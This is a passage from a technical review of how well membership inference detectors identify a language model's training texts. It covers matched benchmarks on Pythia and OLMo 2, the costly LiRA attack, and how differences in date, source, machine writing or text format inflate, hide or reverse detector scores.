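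This split produced the 30 AUCs in the previous section, from six detectors on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The highest AUC was 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. A similar split for OLMo 7B, another openly documented model, gave AUCs of 0.490 to 0.521. With standard errors of about 0.013, an observed 0.513 is compatible with a true AUC of up to about 0.54, so the results exclude a strong signal but not a weak one. The Pythia results also pool every kind of text in the Pile, and Wang and colleagues accept that detectors may still work on parts of it, such as GitHub code. The method needs a public training order and a checkpoint from the first pass through the data. The finished Pythia models were trained for about one and a half passes, which left no non-members to draw.

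Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, had already looked for such exceptions. They ran each detector 4,860 times on Pythia models, varying the kind of text, its length, how they cut it, the model size and the random seed. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52. They counted any AUC above 0.55 as an exception, and found 110 for the loss score and 410 for Min-K%++.

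Some of these exceptions are probably luck. The smallest test sets had 100 texts on each side, and at that size a detector with no information scores above 0.55 about one time in nine. But luck wouldn't explain why Min-K%++ had 8 exceptions on the 160-million-parameter model and 173 on the 12-billion-parameter one. Either larger models retain more of their training text, or they are better at picking up differences between the Pile's two portions.

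### Matching by selection

The broadest matched test so far, *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers much larger models. It comes from a different group than Min-K% and builds its benchmark on OLMo 2, whose developers published the data for every stage of training: pretraining, mid-training (a shorter phase on selected high-quality data) and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant.

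For each of nine data sources, they collected candidate non-members from the same source, either from a held-out portion or from material the developers had left out. They then searched the full training corpus for every run of 13 tokens in each candidate, and kept the candidate only if fewer than 20% of its runs appeared there. In the final set, an average of 5.3% of runs did.

To limit the difference in quality between text the developers rejected and text they kept, Shi, Xiang and colleagues took non-members from just below the developers' quality cut-off and members from just above it. For web pages, the average quality score was 0.01809 for non-members and 0.01811 for members. They then searched the training data for a set of members with nearly the same word frequencies as the non-members, the same number of texts, almost the same number of tokens and, where dates were available, a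 similar spread of dates. A blind word-count classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source.

The study tested 15 fixed scores and 3 detectors that learn from labelled examples on models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Among the fixed scores, zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, had the highest average AUC at 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66, plain loss 0.65, and Min-K%++, designed as an improvement on Min-K%, 0.56. ReCaLL averaged 0.46, partly because it ranked almost every member below the non-members on two sets of maths problems. The best trained detector also reached 0.68 when it learned from the source under test, but fell to 0.61 when it learned from the other eight sources. Removing the matching changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42.

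On pretraining text alone, zlib averaged 0.59 and the best detector 0.61. Even these scores are higher than those from the random split. For models of about 1 billion parameters, zlib scored 0.57 on OLMo 2's pretraining sources and 0.50 on Pythia. The different models and data may explain the gap, but there are two reasons to suspect that some differences between members and non-members remained after matching.

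The 13-token filter resembles the one that Duan and colleagues warned about. It removes non-members that contain many stock phrases, but it can't be applied to members the same way, because every 13-token run in a member occurs in the corpus by definition. Members may therefore contain more stock phrases, which are easy to predict. Matching word frequencies does not correct this, and a word-count classifier would not detect it, since both ignore word order. A fairer filter would also check members, counting only runs that occur in other documents.

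The other is the quality cut-off. For two pretraining sources, academic papers and mathematical web pages, the non-members came from ordinary held-out data, and the more effective detectors averaged 0.50 and 0.57. For general web pages and code, the non-members had failed the developers' quality test, and the averages were between 0.59 and 0.64. Four sources are too few to show whether the cut-off raised the scores. Repetition could also explain the result for general web pages, because each member occurred in the corpus nine times on average.

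Shi, Xiang and colleagues repeated the web-page tests on three models from outside the OLMo family. Every AUC was within 0.04 of its OLMo 2 counterpart, so the weak result is not specific to OLMo 2. But this doesn't rule out a remaining difference between the member and non-member texts, because all these models had trained on the same members.

### Why the stages of training seem to differ

The eight detectors with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 average 0.75 in mid-training, compared with 0.58 in pretraining and 0.65 in post-training, so detection looks much easier in mid-training. The breakdown by data type explains most of this difference. GSM8K and MATH are collections of maths problems for training and testing models.

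| Stage | Data | Average AUC | Occurrences of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General web pages | 0.62 | 9.0 |
| Pretraining | Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Pretraining | Mathematical web pages | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Pretraining | Python code | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| Pretraining | Java code | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Mid-training | GSM8K | 0.88 | 6.0 |
| Mid-training | Stack Exchange, maths | 0.61 | 6.0 |
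| Mid-training | Stack Overflow | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| Post-training | Aya (instructions) | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| Post-training | WildChat (conversations) | 0.62 | 2.0 |
| Post-training | Preference data | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Post-training | GSM8K with worked reasoning | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| Post-training | MATH with worked reasoning | 0.74 | 1.5 |

The benchmark gives each source equal weight within its stage. Mid-training has only two sources, GSM8K at 0.88 and the question-and-answer sites at 0.61, which average about 0.75. Without the three curated maths sets, the stage averages are 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06. Someone who had put GSM8K in the pretraining mix would probably have concluded that pretraining data is easy to detect.

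It is less clear why these sets are so easy to detect. Mathematical content alone doesn't explain it, since mathematical web pages and forum questions are no easier to detect than other text. The number of copies doesn't explain it either. Stack Exchange posts occur as often as GSM8K problems but are harder to detect, and MATH problems are easier to detect than web pages despite occurring far less often. If the count covers only exact copies, though, it would miss reworded versions of the same problem. The tested models were also trained on GSM8K problems in both mid-training and post-training, so the high AUC on GSM8K can't be clearly attributed to either stage.

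The GSM8K result is the most encouraging of the matched tests for detecting contamination, because GSM8K is itself a benchmark. Zlib separated GSM8K members from non-members with an AUC of 0.89 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 0.99 on the 32-billion-parameter version. On the later OLMo 3 models, its AUCs were 0.98 and 1.00.

Detectors do better on larger models, but the improvement levels off. The average AUC of the more effective fixed scores rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, then by only 0.01 at 32 billion. A ceiling may explain part of the leveling off, since an AUC of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. But it can't explain all of it, because zlib's AUC on pretraining text rose only from 0.57 to 0.61 across the entire range of sizes.

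### What a much more expensive detector finds

Near-chance results leave two possibilities: training on a text once leaves no trace, or the usual scores are too crude to find it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tested this with LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack. Most cheap scores compare one text with another, whereas LiRA compares each text with itself under different training histories:

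1. Start with a pool of texts twice the size of the training set, and train the target model on a random half.
2. Train 128 reference models by the same recipe, each on its own random half. Any given text is then in the training data of about 64 of them.
3. For each text, collect the reference models' losses. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the text and another to the losses of those that did not.
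4. Find the target model's loss on both curves. The score is the height of the first curve at that point divided by the height of the second.

Suppose models not trained on a text have an average loss of 3.00 on it, models trained on it average 2.95, and the standard deviation is 0.08 in both groups. A target loss of 2.93 is then about 1.4 times as likely if the text was a member. If the gap and spread were the same for every text, LiRA would have an AUC of 0.67. If the texts also differed in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the plain loss score would have an AUC of 0.53 on the same model, because it doesn't separate the effect of training from the easiness of the text. Training lowers the loss by the same amount in both cases, but LiRA detects it better because it uses the reference models to estimate how difficult each text is.

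Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on web text. In their main experiment, each model made a single pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The AUC was 0.592 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million, 0.689 at 302 million, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at 1 billion. The members and non-members were random halves of one pool, so differences between the two sets of text can't explain these values. A single pass over a text therefore leaves a detectable trace, at least in models of this size.

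The individual values depend a good deal on the training set-up. The same 140-million-parameter design gave 0.678 in one experiment and 0.573 after the first pass of another, which used quite different learning rates. The comparison with Pythia is also loose, because Pythia's smaller models were trained on far more text per parameter. They may therefore retain less of each text, and LiRA might do worse on them too.

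More passes over the training data made detection much easier, as Duan and colleagues' first explanation predicts. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on only about 500,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. Removing duplicates barely changed the AUC, from 0.683 to 0.680, but only about 4% of the texts were removed.

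LiRA takes too much computation for most audits. The largest target model was trained on 20.4 billion tokens, so training 128 reference models the same way would take about 2.6 trillion. The auditor also needs the developer's training recipe and data from the same distribution. LiRA is weaker with fewer reference models. Its AUC was 0.594 with four of each kind, compared with 0.678 with 64 of each. Another method, RMIA, did better with four of each, at 0.643, but improved little with more. Going from 128 to 256 of each kind improved LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%, so adding even more models would probably not help much.

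### Why a fair average AUC gives few confident labels

A detector with an AUC of 0.68 can confidently label very few texts. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At that threshold, about five in six of its flags are right when half of the audited texts are members, but about two in three are wrong when only one text in ten is a member.

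Real scores can be worse at the top of the ranking than this calculation suggests. Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA on a pool in which half of the texts were members. LiRA had an AUC of 0.678, but only 713 of the 1,000 texts it scored highest were members. Asking the model to complete those 1,000 texts would not have shown which were members. Given a text's first 50 tokens, the model had at most a 0.7% chance of producing the real next 50, and for most of the texts the chance was practically zero.

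An average AUC can also differ from the AUC for every type of text it includes. Zlib's average of 0.68 on OLMo 2 combines near-perfect separation of GSM8K problems in the largest model with much weaker results on pretraining text. An auditor who relies on that average will overestimate Zlib's reliability on news articles and may underestimate it on leaked maths problems.

Turning scores into labels also requires a threshold, which the AUC does not provide. Chen and colleagues computed the best threshold for each detector in each setting and found that it varied with the kind of text and the model size, and sometimes between samples of the same kind of text. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members on one source may therefore wrongly flag many more on another.

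Individual labels can be unstable even when the AUC is steady. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same texts, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data. They attacked every copy with the same reference models. The AUC barely moved from 0.752, but at a 2% false-positive rate, 18% of members received labels that were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the copies. The share was 40% under a looser definition that counts any text flagged in roughly 28% to 72% of the copies.

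Hayes and colleagues argue that a correct label of this kind is a lucky hit, because retraining the model could easily reverse it. This is a fair objection to the claim that the method reliably identifies that text, but it is less damaging to a flag on the one model that an auditor has. A member flagged in half of the copies is flagged 25 times as often as the average non-member, so the flag is still substantial evidence. Some of the instability may be real variation in what each copy retained, since texts used late in training tended to be easier to detect than those used early. The instability does more harm to negative labels, because the detector labels these members "non-member" about half of the time.

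## How differences between the texts imitate, hide or reverse membership

Most published tests of detectors compared texts that a model had probably seen with unmatched texts that it could not have seen. The two groups differed in date, source or style as well as in membership. These differences can raise a detector's AUC, lower it to chance (one half) or push it below chance.

### The score gap as a sum

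For a score that is meant to be higher for members, the gap between the two groups' averages has two parts:

gap = membership signal + content difference.

The content difference is how much higher the members would score than the non-members if the model had trained on neither group. It is negative if the non-members would score higher. Training on the members accounts for the rest of the observed gap.

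If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, so does the difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's. The mean of that difference is the gap, and its variance is the sum of the two groups' variances. The AUC is the probability that the difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

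Suppose that the plain loss score has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group and that training raised the members' scores by 0.1. The square root of the summed variances is then 0.707.

| Non-members compared with members | Content difference | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally predictable (matched) | 0 | +0.1 | 0.56 |
| Harder to predict | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.71 |
| Slightly easier | −0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
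| Easier | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.39 |

In the last row the detector is inverted, although training did raise the members' scores. With a content difference of +0.3, a model that retained nothing from the members would have an AUC of 0.66, higher than the 0.56 from a real signal on matched sets. An AUC alone can't separate the effect of training from the content difference, because it combines both in one number. Small mismatches matter too, since a content difference of 0.1 in loss is only a 10% difference in perplexity.

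In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested a detector on audio language models, which take sound as well as text as input. They compared recordings from two datasets that a model had trained on, and the detector told the datasets apart with an AUC of 1.0. Every recording was a member, so the detector was recognising the dataset. The detector was a classifier that learned from labelled examples how to combine 30 measurements of the model's output, so it could adapt to any difference between the datasets. A fixed formula could not have adapted, so the direction of its scores would have depended on how the datasets happened to differ.

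The same thing can happen between the training and test portions of one dataset. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, the detector had an AUC of 0.94 for one of the two models. A blind baseline that used only acoustic features of the recordings had an AUC of 0.998. On the two datasets where all the blind baselines had AUCs close to 0.5, the detector's AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.52.

### Date cut-offs

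The simplest way to find texts that are certain to be non-members is to take ones written after the model was trained. Shi, Ajith and colleagues, who introduced Min-K%, built a widely used test set called WikiMIA this way. Its members are passages from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023.

This kind of cut-off usually raises the AUC. Later texts contain names and events that the model could not have learned in training, so it tends to predict these texts less well than older ones, whether or not it trained on the particular older texts in the test. Duan and colleagues found that detectors performed better as the gap in dates between members and non-members widened.

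The two halves of WikiMIA are also easy to tell apart without a language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, first labelled a passage a member if the latest date mentioned in it fell before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, this rule identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published detector, Min-K%++. A classifier based only on which words occur in a passage identified 94.7%. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a similar word-count classifier and got an AUC of 0.99. The words it relied on most included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

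Das and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven more test sets, one of them made of image captions.

| Test set | Measure | Best published detector | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all dates against one month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
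| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Das and colleagues describe the published detectors as performing "worse than chance" on these sets, meaning worse than a guess made without the model. None of the AUCs is below one half, so the scores are not inverted.

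The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, because the blind classifiers trained on labelled examples from each test set, while most detectors are fixed formulas. Three of the eight results are also close to ties. Even so, if a program that never uses the model can match a detector's result, that result is not evidence that the detector found anything in the model, though it doesn't prove that the detector found nothing. A detector that beats a word-count classifier may just be using a difference that word counts miss, such as word order.

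A blind baseline also doesn't show which way a particular score will move. Its classifier learns from labels that "2023" marks a non-member, but the year may have little effect on the language model's loss. A blind AUC of 0.99 means that the texts differ, but the resulting content difference for a given detector could be positive, negative or close to zero.

Narrowing the gap in dates reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. In one arXiv test, the members were papers of any age and the non-members all came from March 2023. Das and colleagues labelled a paper a member if it cited only work from before 2022, and caught 10.6% of members with no false positives. A later version of the test took its members from February 2023 only. March papers were still about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from that month's submissions to a computer-vision conference. These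 words help identify non-members, but the words that identify members were much weaker signals. A classifier built on them caught 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, close to the 1% expected by chance.

Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new detectors that developers had tested on WikiMIA, BookMIA or other flawed sets assembled in a similar way. They ran five of the newer detectors against Pythia-6.9B on a moderately filtered split of the Pile, leaving out GitHub code, and none did significantly better than chance.

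### Collecting the same source twice

Matching the dates of members and non-members isn't enough if the two groups were collected differently. One test used books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain works. The members were in a collection assembled in February 2019, and the non-members were added to the library later. The test included only books first published between 1850 and 1910, to avoid a difference in period.

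But the library had changed its pages in the meantime. For example, links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". By searching the first 1,000 characters of each book for short strings like these, Das and colleagues caught 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book, where the library's standard text appears, and their word-count classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. Its most useful words included old spellings such as "mediæval" and racial terms that were less common in the later additions.

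BookMIA has the same kind of problem. Its members are books that GPT-3 had memorised, and its non-members were first published in 2023 or later. The word-count classifier of Meeus and colleagues reached 0.94 on it, partly by using whether contractions such as "didn't" were written out. Das and colleagues checked whether their own classifier was only recognising authors or characters. When no author appeared in both the training and test data, its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, still far above chance. The Books3 audit described earlier used the same contrast between memorised and recent books to set its threshold, so its labels may partly reflect these differences in date and formatting.

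The members and non-members in LAION-MI were matched more carefully. The model under test had trained on image captions that were mostly in English. The non-members were machine-translated captions from other languages, narrowed to a subset that a classifier found hard to tell from the members on average. The groups still differed in rare cases, because some members contained Russian letters or non-breaking spaces, which the translation program almost never produced. Using strings like these, Das and colleagues caught 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, more than three times as many as the best detector. Matching on average can therefore leave a few easy cases, which determine the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

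Such differences in collection can push a fixed score either way, and the direction is hard to know in advance. Unfamiliar formatting makes a text harder for the model to predict, and standard text that recurs in thousands of files makes it easier, so the effect depends on which group has more of each.

### Removing duplicates from one side

A random split can also become unbalanced if someone later removes overlapping texts from only one side. Filtering the non-members leaves the unusual ones, which tends to raise the AUC. Removing duplicates only from the training data should lower it, because the held-out data keep their repeated and widely copied passages, which are easy to predict.

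Meeus and colleagues measured the first effect by running their word-count classifier on the Pile's original random split and on the two filtered versions that Duan and colleagues released. The mild filter drops non-members if more than 80% of their 13-word runs occur in the training data. The strict filter is the seven-word filter from the previous section.

| Kind of text | Random split | Mild filter | Strict filter |
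|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| General web pages | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| arXiv papers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Maths problems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| GitHub code | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The mild filter caused no visible harm except on code, where overlap is so common that the non-members left after filtering are mostly outliers. This also weakens the one exception in Duan and colleagues' results, where detectors did well on GitHub code under the mild filter.

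The blind AUCs also help explain the gains that Duan and colleagues saw under the strict filter. On biomedical papers, word counts alone do almost as well as Min-K% did, but on Wikipedia they fall well short of the loss score's 0.67. The rest of the Wikipedia increase could be a membership signal that the overlap had hidden, or a difference in the texts that word counts don't capture.

### Machine-written non-members

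Some researchers avoid both date differences and overlap by having a language model write the non-members, since no model can have been trained on text that did not yet exist. But machine-written text is easy for language models to predict, which lowers the AUC, often to far below one half.

Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured the effect on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model trained on the Pile. They started with human-written members and non-members from Wikipedia. They then had another model continue the first 30 tokens of each non-member to as many as 200 tokens, and replaced the original with the result.

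| Writer of the non-members | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

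Every row has the same members and model, so the membership signal stays the same and only the content difference changes. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the fall in the loss score's AUC from 0.66 to 0.20 means the gap fell from about +0.4 to −0.85, in units of the square root in the formula.

Naseh and Mireshghallah conclude that every detector except zlib confuses machine-written text with training data. The reference score only partly fits this conclusion. It drops sharply when GPT-Neo wrote the text, but stays above 0.5 for text from the Llama models and GPT-3.5. It probably stays higher there because both the model under test and the reference model assign a low loss to text from an unrelated model, so subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the text's advantage. On arXiv papers, the plain loss score was also above 0.5 for text from Llama 2 (0.69) and GPT-3.5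 (0.61).

They also suggest that zlib is more robust, but its AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.96 when Llama 2 wrote the non-members. The membership signal hadn't changed, so this rise is as artificial as the falls. It may have happened because the generated texts were shorter or more repetitive and so compressed to smaller files, which lowers their zlib scores. A researcher who tested only zlib on this set would have reported an almost perfect detector.

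Detectors of machine-written text use many of the same formulas as membership detectors. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that the two tasks have the same best score in an idealised setting. That score is the ratio p/q, where p is the probability the model gives a text and q is the text's probability in human writing as a whole.

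For machine-written text this follows from a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To decide which of two distributions produced a text, the most powerful test at any false-positive rate uses the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two. For membership, the argument has three steps:

1. Assume that the model has unlimited capacity and has fitted its N training texts perfectly. Then p is simply the share of training texts that are copies of the text in question, so there are k = Np copies.
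2. If nobody put the text in deliberately, the number of copies follows a binomial distribution with N draws and probability q. If somebody did, it is one plus a binomial with N − 1 draws.
3. Divide the probability of k copies in the second case by that in the first. Everything cancels except k/(Nq), which equals p/q.

For example, if a text has a probability of one in a million and the training data contains a million texts, we expect one copy by chance. If the model's probability implies two copies, the ratio is 2, so the evidence favours membership by two to one.

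No real language model fits its data this way. Real models also assign probability to texts outside their training data, including texts they would generate themselves, so p/q can be high for a text they weren't trained on. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that real models usually make only one pass over their data and that other scores may do better in practice. The proof explains why the same formulas appear in both fields, but it doesn't predict how well any of them will work.

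They also ranked detectors from both fields on both tasks, and the two rankings correlated at about 0.7. Binoculars, a detector designed for machine-written text, came first in both. The membership ranking came from Pythia models on the mildly filtered Pile split, where AUCs are close to chance, so the ranked detectors differed little in AUC. Zlib was comparatively poor at spotting machine-written text, which fits its odd behaviour in the experiment above.

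The effect may also occur outside deliberate experiments. Naseh and Mireshghallah warn that researchers could unknowingly collect machine-written web pages as non-members. Non-members chosen by a date cut-off would then differ from members in two opposing ways, because text about recent events is harder for a model to predict and machine-written prose is easier.

### Quality filters and unmatched samples

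Non-members drawn from texts that a developer's quality filter rejected can raise or lower the AUC. If the filter favours fluent, conventional prose, the rejected texts are harder to predict and the AUC rises. If it removes repetitive text, the rejected texts may be easier to predict and the AUC of the loss score falls.

To measure the effect of such differences, Shi, Xiang and colleagues undid the matching in their OLMo 2 benchmark. They kept the non-members but drew the members at random from the training data, controlling only the number of texts and total tokens. For general web pages, the members' average quality score rose from 0.018 to 0.131. The randomly drawn academic papers were on average almost nine years older than the matched ones, and the forum posts had about twice as many votes. For code and mathematical web pages, the main change was in vocabulary. They left out the two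 sets of maths problems with worked solutions and GSM8K, because random members there hardly differed from matched ones.

Each of the 14 detectors had a statistically clear change in AUC on three to six of the seven sources. Each detector's largest change was between 0.09 and 0.42, with an average of 0.22. The changes had no consistent direction. On the same mathematical web pages, the AUC of the loss score rose by 0.29 while that of zlib fell by 0.31.

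Adding these changes to the matched AUCs shows where the mismatch moved a detector's AUC across 0.5. The figures are averages over the four model sizes, and the last column may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Source | Detector | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | Loss | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Mathematical web pages | Min-K% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mathematical web pages | Zlib | 0.59 | 0.28 |
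| Mathematical web pages | Lowercase | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mathematical web pages | PAC | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Academic papers | Loss | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Academic papers | Zlib | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Code | Zlib | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Code | Min-K%++ | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The lowercase score compares a text's loss with that of the same text in lowercase, and PAC compares the text with versions in which some words have swapped places. Both scores became inverted there, although they had been among the better detectors on matched mathematical pages.

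The loss and zlib scores can disagree because zlib divides the loss by the compressed size. Suppose a member has a loss of 2.0 and compresses to 1,000 bytes, and a non-member has a loss of 2.5 and compresses to 2,000. The loss score ranks the member higher, but the zlib scores are −0.002 and −0.00125, which rank the non-member higher. On mathematical pages the random members were easier to predict, so they must typically have compressed to smaller files as well. This can happen even when the two groups have equal totals, because a group with a few very long pages and many short ones can have the same average length as a group of medium-sized pages. In most pairs, the text from the first group would then be the shorter one.

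The results for code show the effect of a repetition filter. OLMo 2's developers rejected files in which one word made up more than 30% of the text. The non-members are close to that limit, while the most common word makes up 9% of a typical random member. Repetitive files compress well, which lowers the non-members' zlib scores and could explain the rise to 0.89. The loss score rose by 0.04, although it should have fallen because repetition is easy to predict. Other differences between the files evidently outweighed the repetition.

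The quality filter for general web pages had a milder effect. The loss score rose from 0.64 to 0.70, and the zlib score hardly changed. For forum posts, where the filter uses votes, the loss score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 while the zlib score rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Dates also shifted in both sources, so these changes can't be attributed to quality alone.

The largest change was EM-MIA's rise of 0.42, to about 0.97, on mathematical web pages. The benchmark reports the best of four starting scores for this detector on each set of texts, and choosing after the fact may have added to the increase. The detectors that don't rely directly on a text's probability moved by at most 0.12, but most of them started close to chance, so their scores had little room to fall.

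### Can a detector tuned to the shift still be useful?

An auditor almost never has known non-members that match the texts under audit. For some questions, a detector should learn to use the differences instead of ignoring them. For example, a text written after training ended is a non-member, and an auditor who knows its date should say so, but reaching that conclusion requires no access to the model.

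The argument fails for texts whose membership is in doubt. In the example from the start of this section, older members score 0.3 higher than newer non-members because of their content and another 0.1 higher because of training. An auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of the newer non-members exceed it. About 20% of members exceed it, so a flag seems four times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The auditor then applies the threshold to old texts, some of which the developer never used. Those unused texts also score 0.3 higher because of their content, and about 15% of them exceed the threshold. The real false-positive rate is therefore three times the nominal one, and a flag is only 1.3 times as likely for a member as for a comparable non-member.

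In a copyright dispute, the claimant's book is usually old enough to have been in the training data, but so are many books that the developer never used. A detector that has mainly learned to recognise older books will flag the unused books too.

Tuning a detector on one kind of text is risky because it may not work on another, and the OLMo 2 results are discouraging even on matched sets. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best trained detector identified 26% of members when trained on the same source and 14% when trained on the other eight. Zlib, which needs no training, identified 28%. A second trained detector, MIA-Tuner, had an AUC of 0.55 on sources it was trained on and 0.49 on others. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues pooled all nine sources without identifying the source of each text to the detector, the best trained detector's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.60, while the fixed scores lost only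 0.02 on average. A detector tuned to a content difference would probably transfer even less well, since that difference can reverse between sources.

It is better to measure a known shift and remove it. Das and colleagues point to DataComp-LM, a project that trained models on random portions of a much larger collection of web pages. Researchers can draw non-members from the unused portion and apply the same quality filter that the developers applied to the training data. For models without such a split, Meeus and colleagues propose comparing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection. This borrows from regression discontinuity design, a method economists use when a rule takes effect at a sharp cut-off. If scores drift slowly with date, a sudden step at the cut-off is evidence of membership. The arXiv papers from February and March 2023 show how closely the two groups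 can match, but the result applies only to texts written around the cut-off.

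## Detectors that add context, and why templated text reverses them

Even on matched texts, a detector can invert if training moves its score in the opposite direction to what its designers assumed. The clearest measured case is ReCaLL, a context-based detector, on the maths problems in the matched OLMo 2 benchmark.

### How ReCaLL works

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, join a few known non-members into a prefix P. They then measure the average log-probability per token of the candidate text x twice, once alone and once after the prefix:

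ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x).

Both values are negative, so the ratio is positive. If the prefix makes a text harder to predict, say from −2.0 to −2.2, the score is 1.10. If it makes the text easier to predict, from −2.0 to −1.8, the score is 0.90.

High scores count as evidence of membership. Xie and colleagues expect an unfamiliar prefix to disturb the model's predictions more on a memorised text than on one it has never seen. They compare the prefix to a small amount of further training, citing work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input.

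On WikiMIA, the test set split by date, ReCaLL averaged an AUC of 0.90 to 0.91, compared with about 0.75 for the runner-up, Min-K%++. On the more closely matched Pile sets of Duan and colleagues, it averaged between 0.53 and 0.57.

The test design probably contributed to the WikiMIA result. Xie and colleagues tried prefixes of 1 to 12 examples and reported the best result, although even one example beat the other detectors. They also drew the prefix from WikiMIA's own non-members, which are all about events since 2023. Such a prefix could make other recent passages easier to predict without doing the same for the older members, so members would score higher even if the model had memorised nothing. Prefixes written by a language model worked about as well, so shared dates may not be the whole explanation.

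The unmatched version of the OLMo 2 benchmark somewhat supports this suspicion. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues replaced the matched members with random ones, ReCaLL's AUC rose clearly on four of seven sources and fell clearly on none. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.76, was on academic papers, where the random members were much older.

### The inversion on maths problems

Averaged over four model sizes, ReCaLL's AUC on the matched sets was 0.10 for GSM8K, 0.09 for GSM8K with worked reasoning and 0.45 for MATH with worked reasoning.

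| Data | Detector | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Loss | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GSM8K | ReCaLL | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| GSM8K with worked reasoning | Loss | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K with worked reasoning | ReCaLL | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MATH with worked reasoning | Loss | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MATH with worked reasoning | ReCaLL | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

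Sampling noise can't explain the two GSM8K rows. The plain GSM8K test has more than 900 texts on each side, so the standard error at chance is about 0.013, and even the score closest to chance, 0.32, is 13 standard errors below 0.5. The MATH result is less clear because that test has only 133 texts on each side, which gives a standard error of about 0.035. The 13-billion-parameter model scores well below chance and the 7-billion one probably scores below it, but the other two models' scores are indistinguishable from chance.

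Shi, Xiang and colleagues attribute the inversion to the rigid format of GSM8K problems. Each is a short word problem with a solution in a standard layout, so a prefix of other GSM8K problems works as a demonstration and improves the model's predictions on members instead of disrupting them. The length of the prefix doesn't seem to matter much. The inversion on GSM8K was nearly complete for all three larger models, even though their prefixes had different numbers of examples (3, 7 and 12), each chosen on separate development data.

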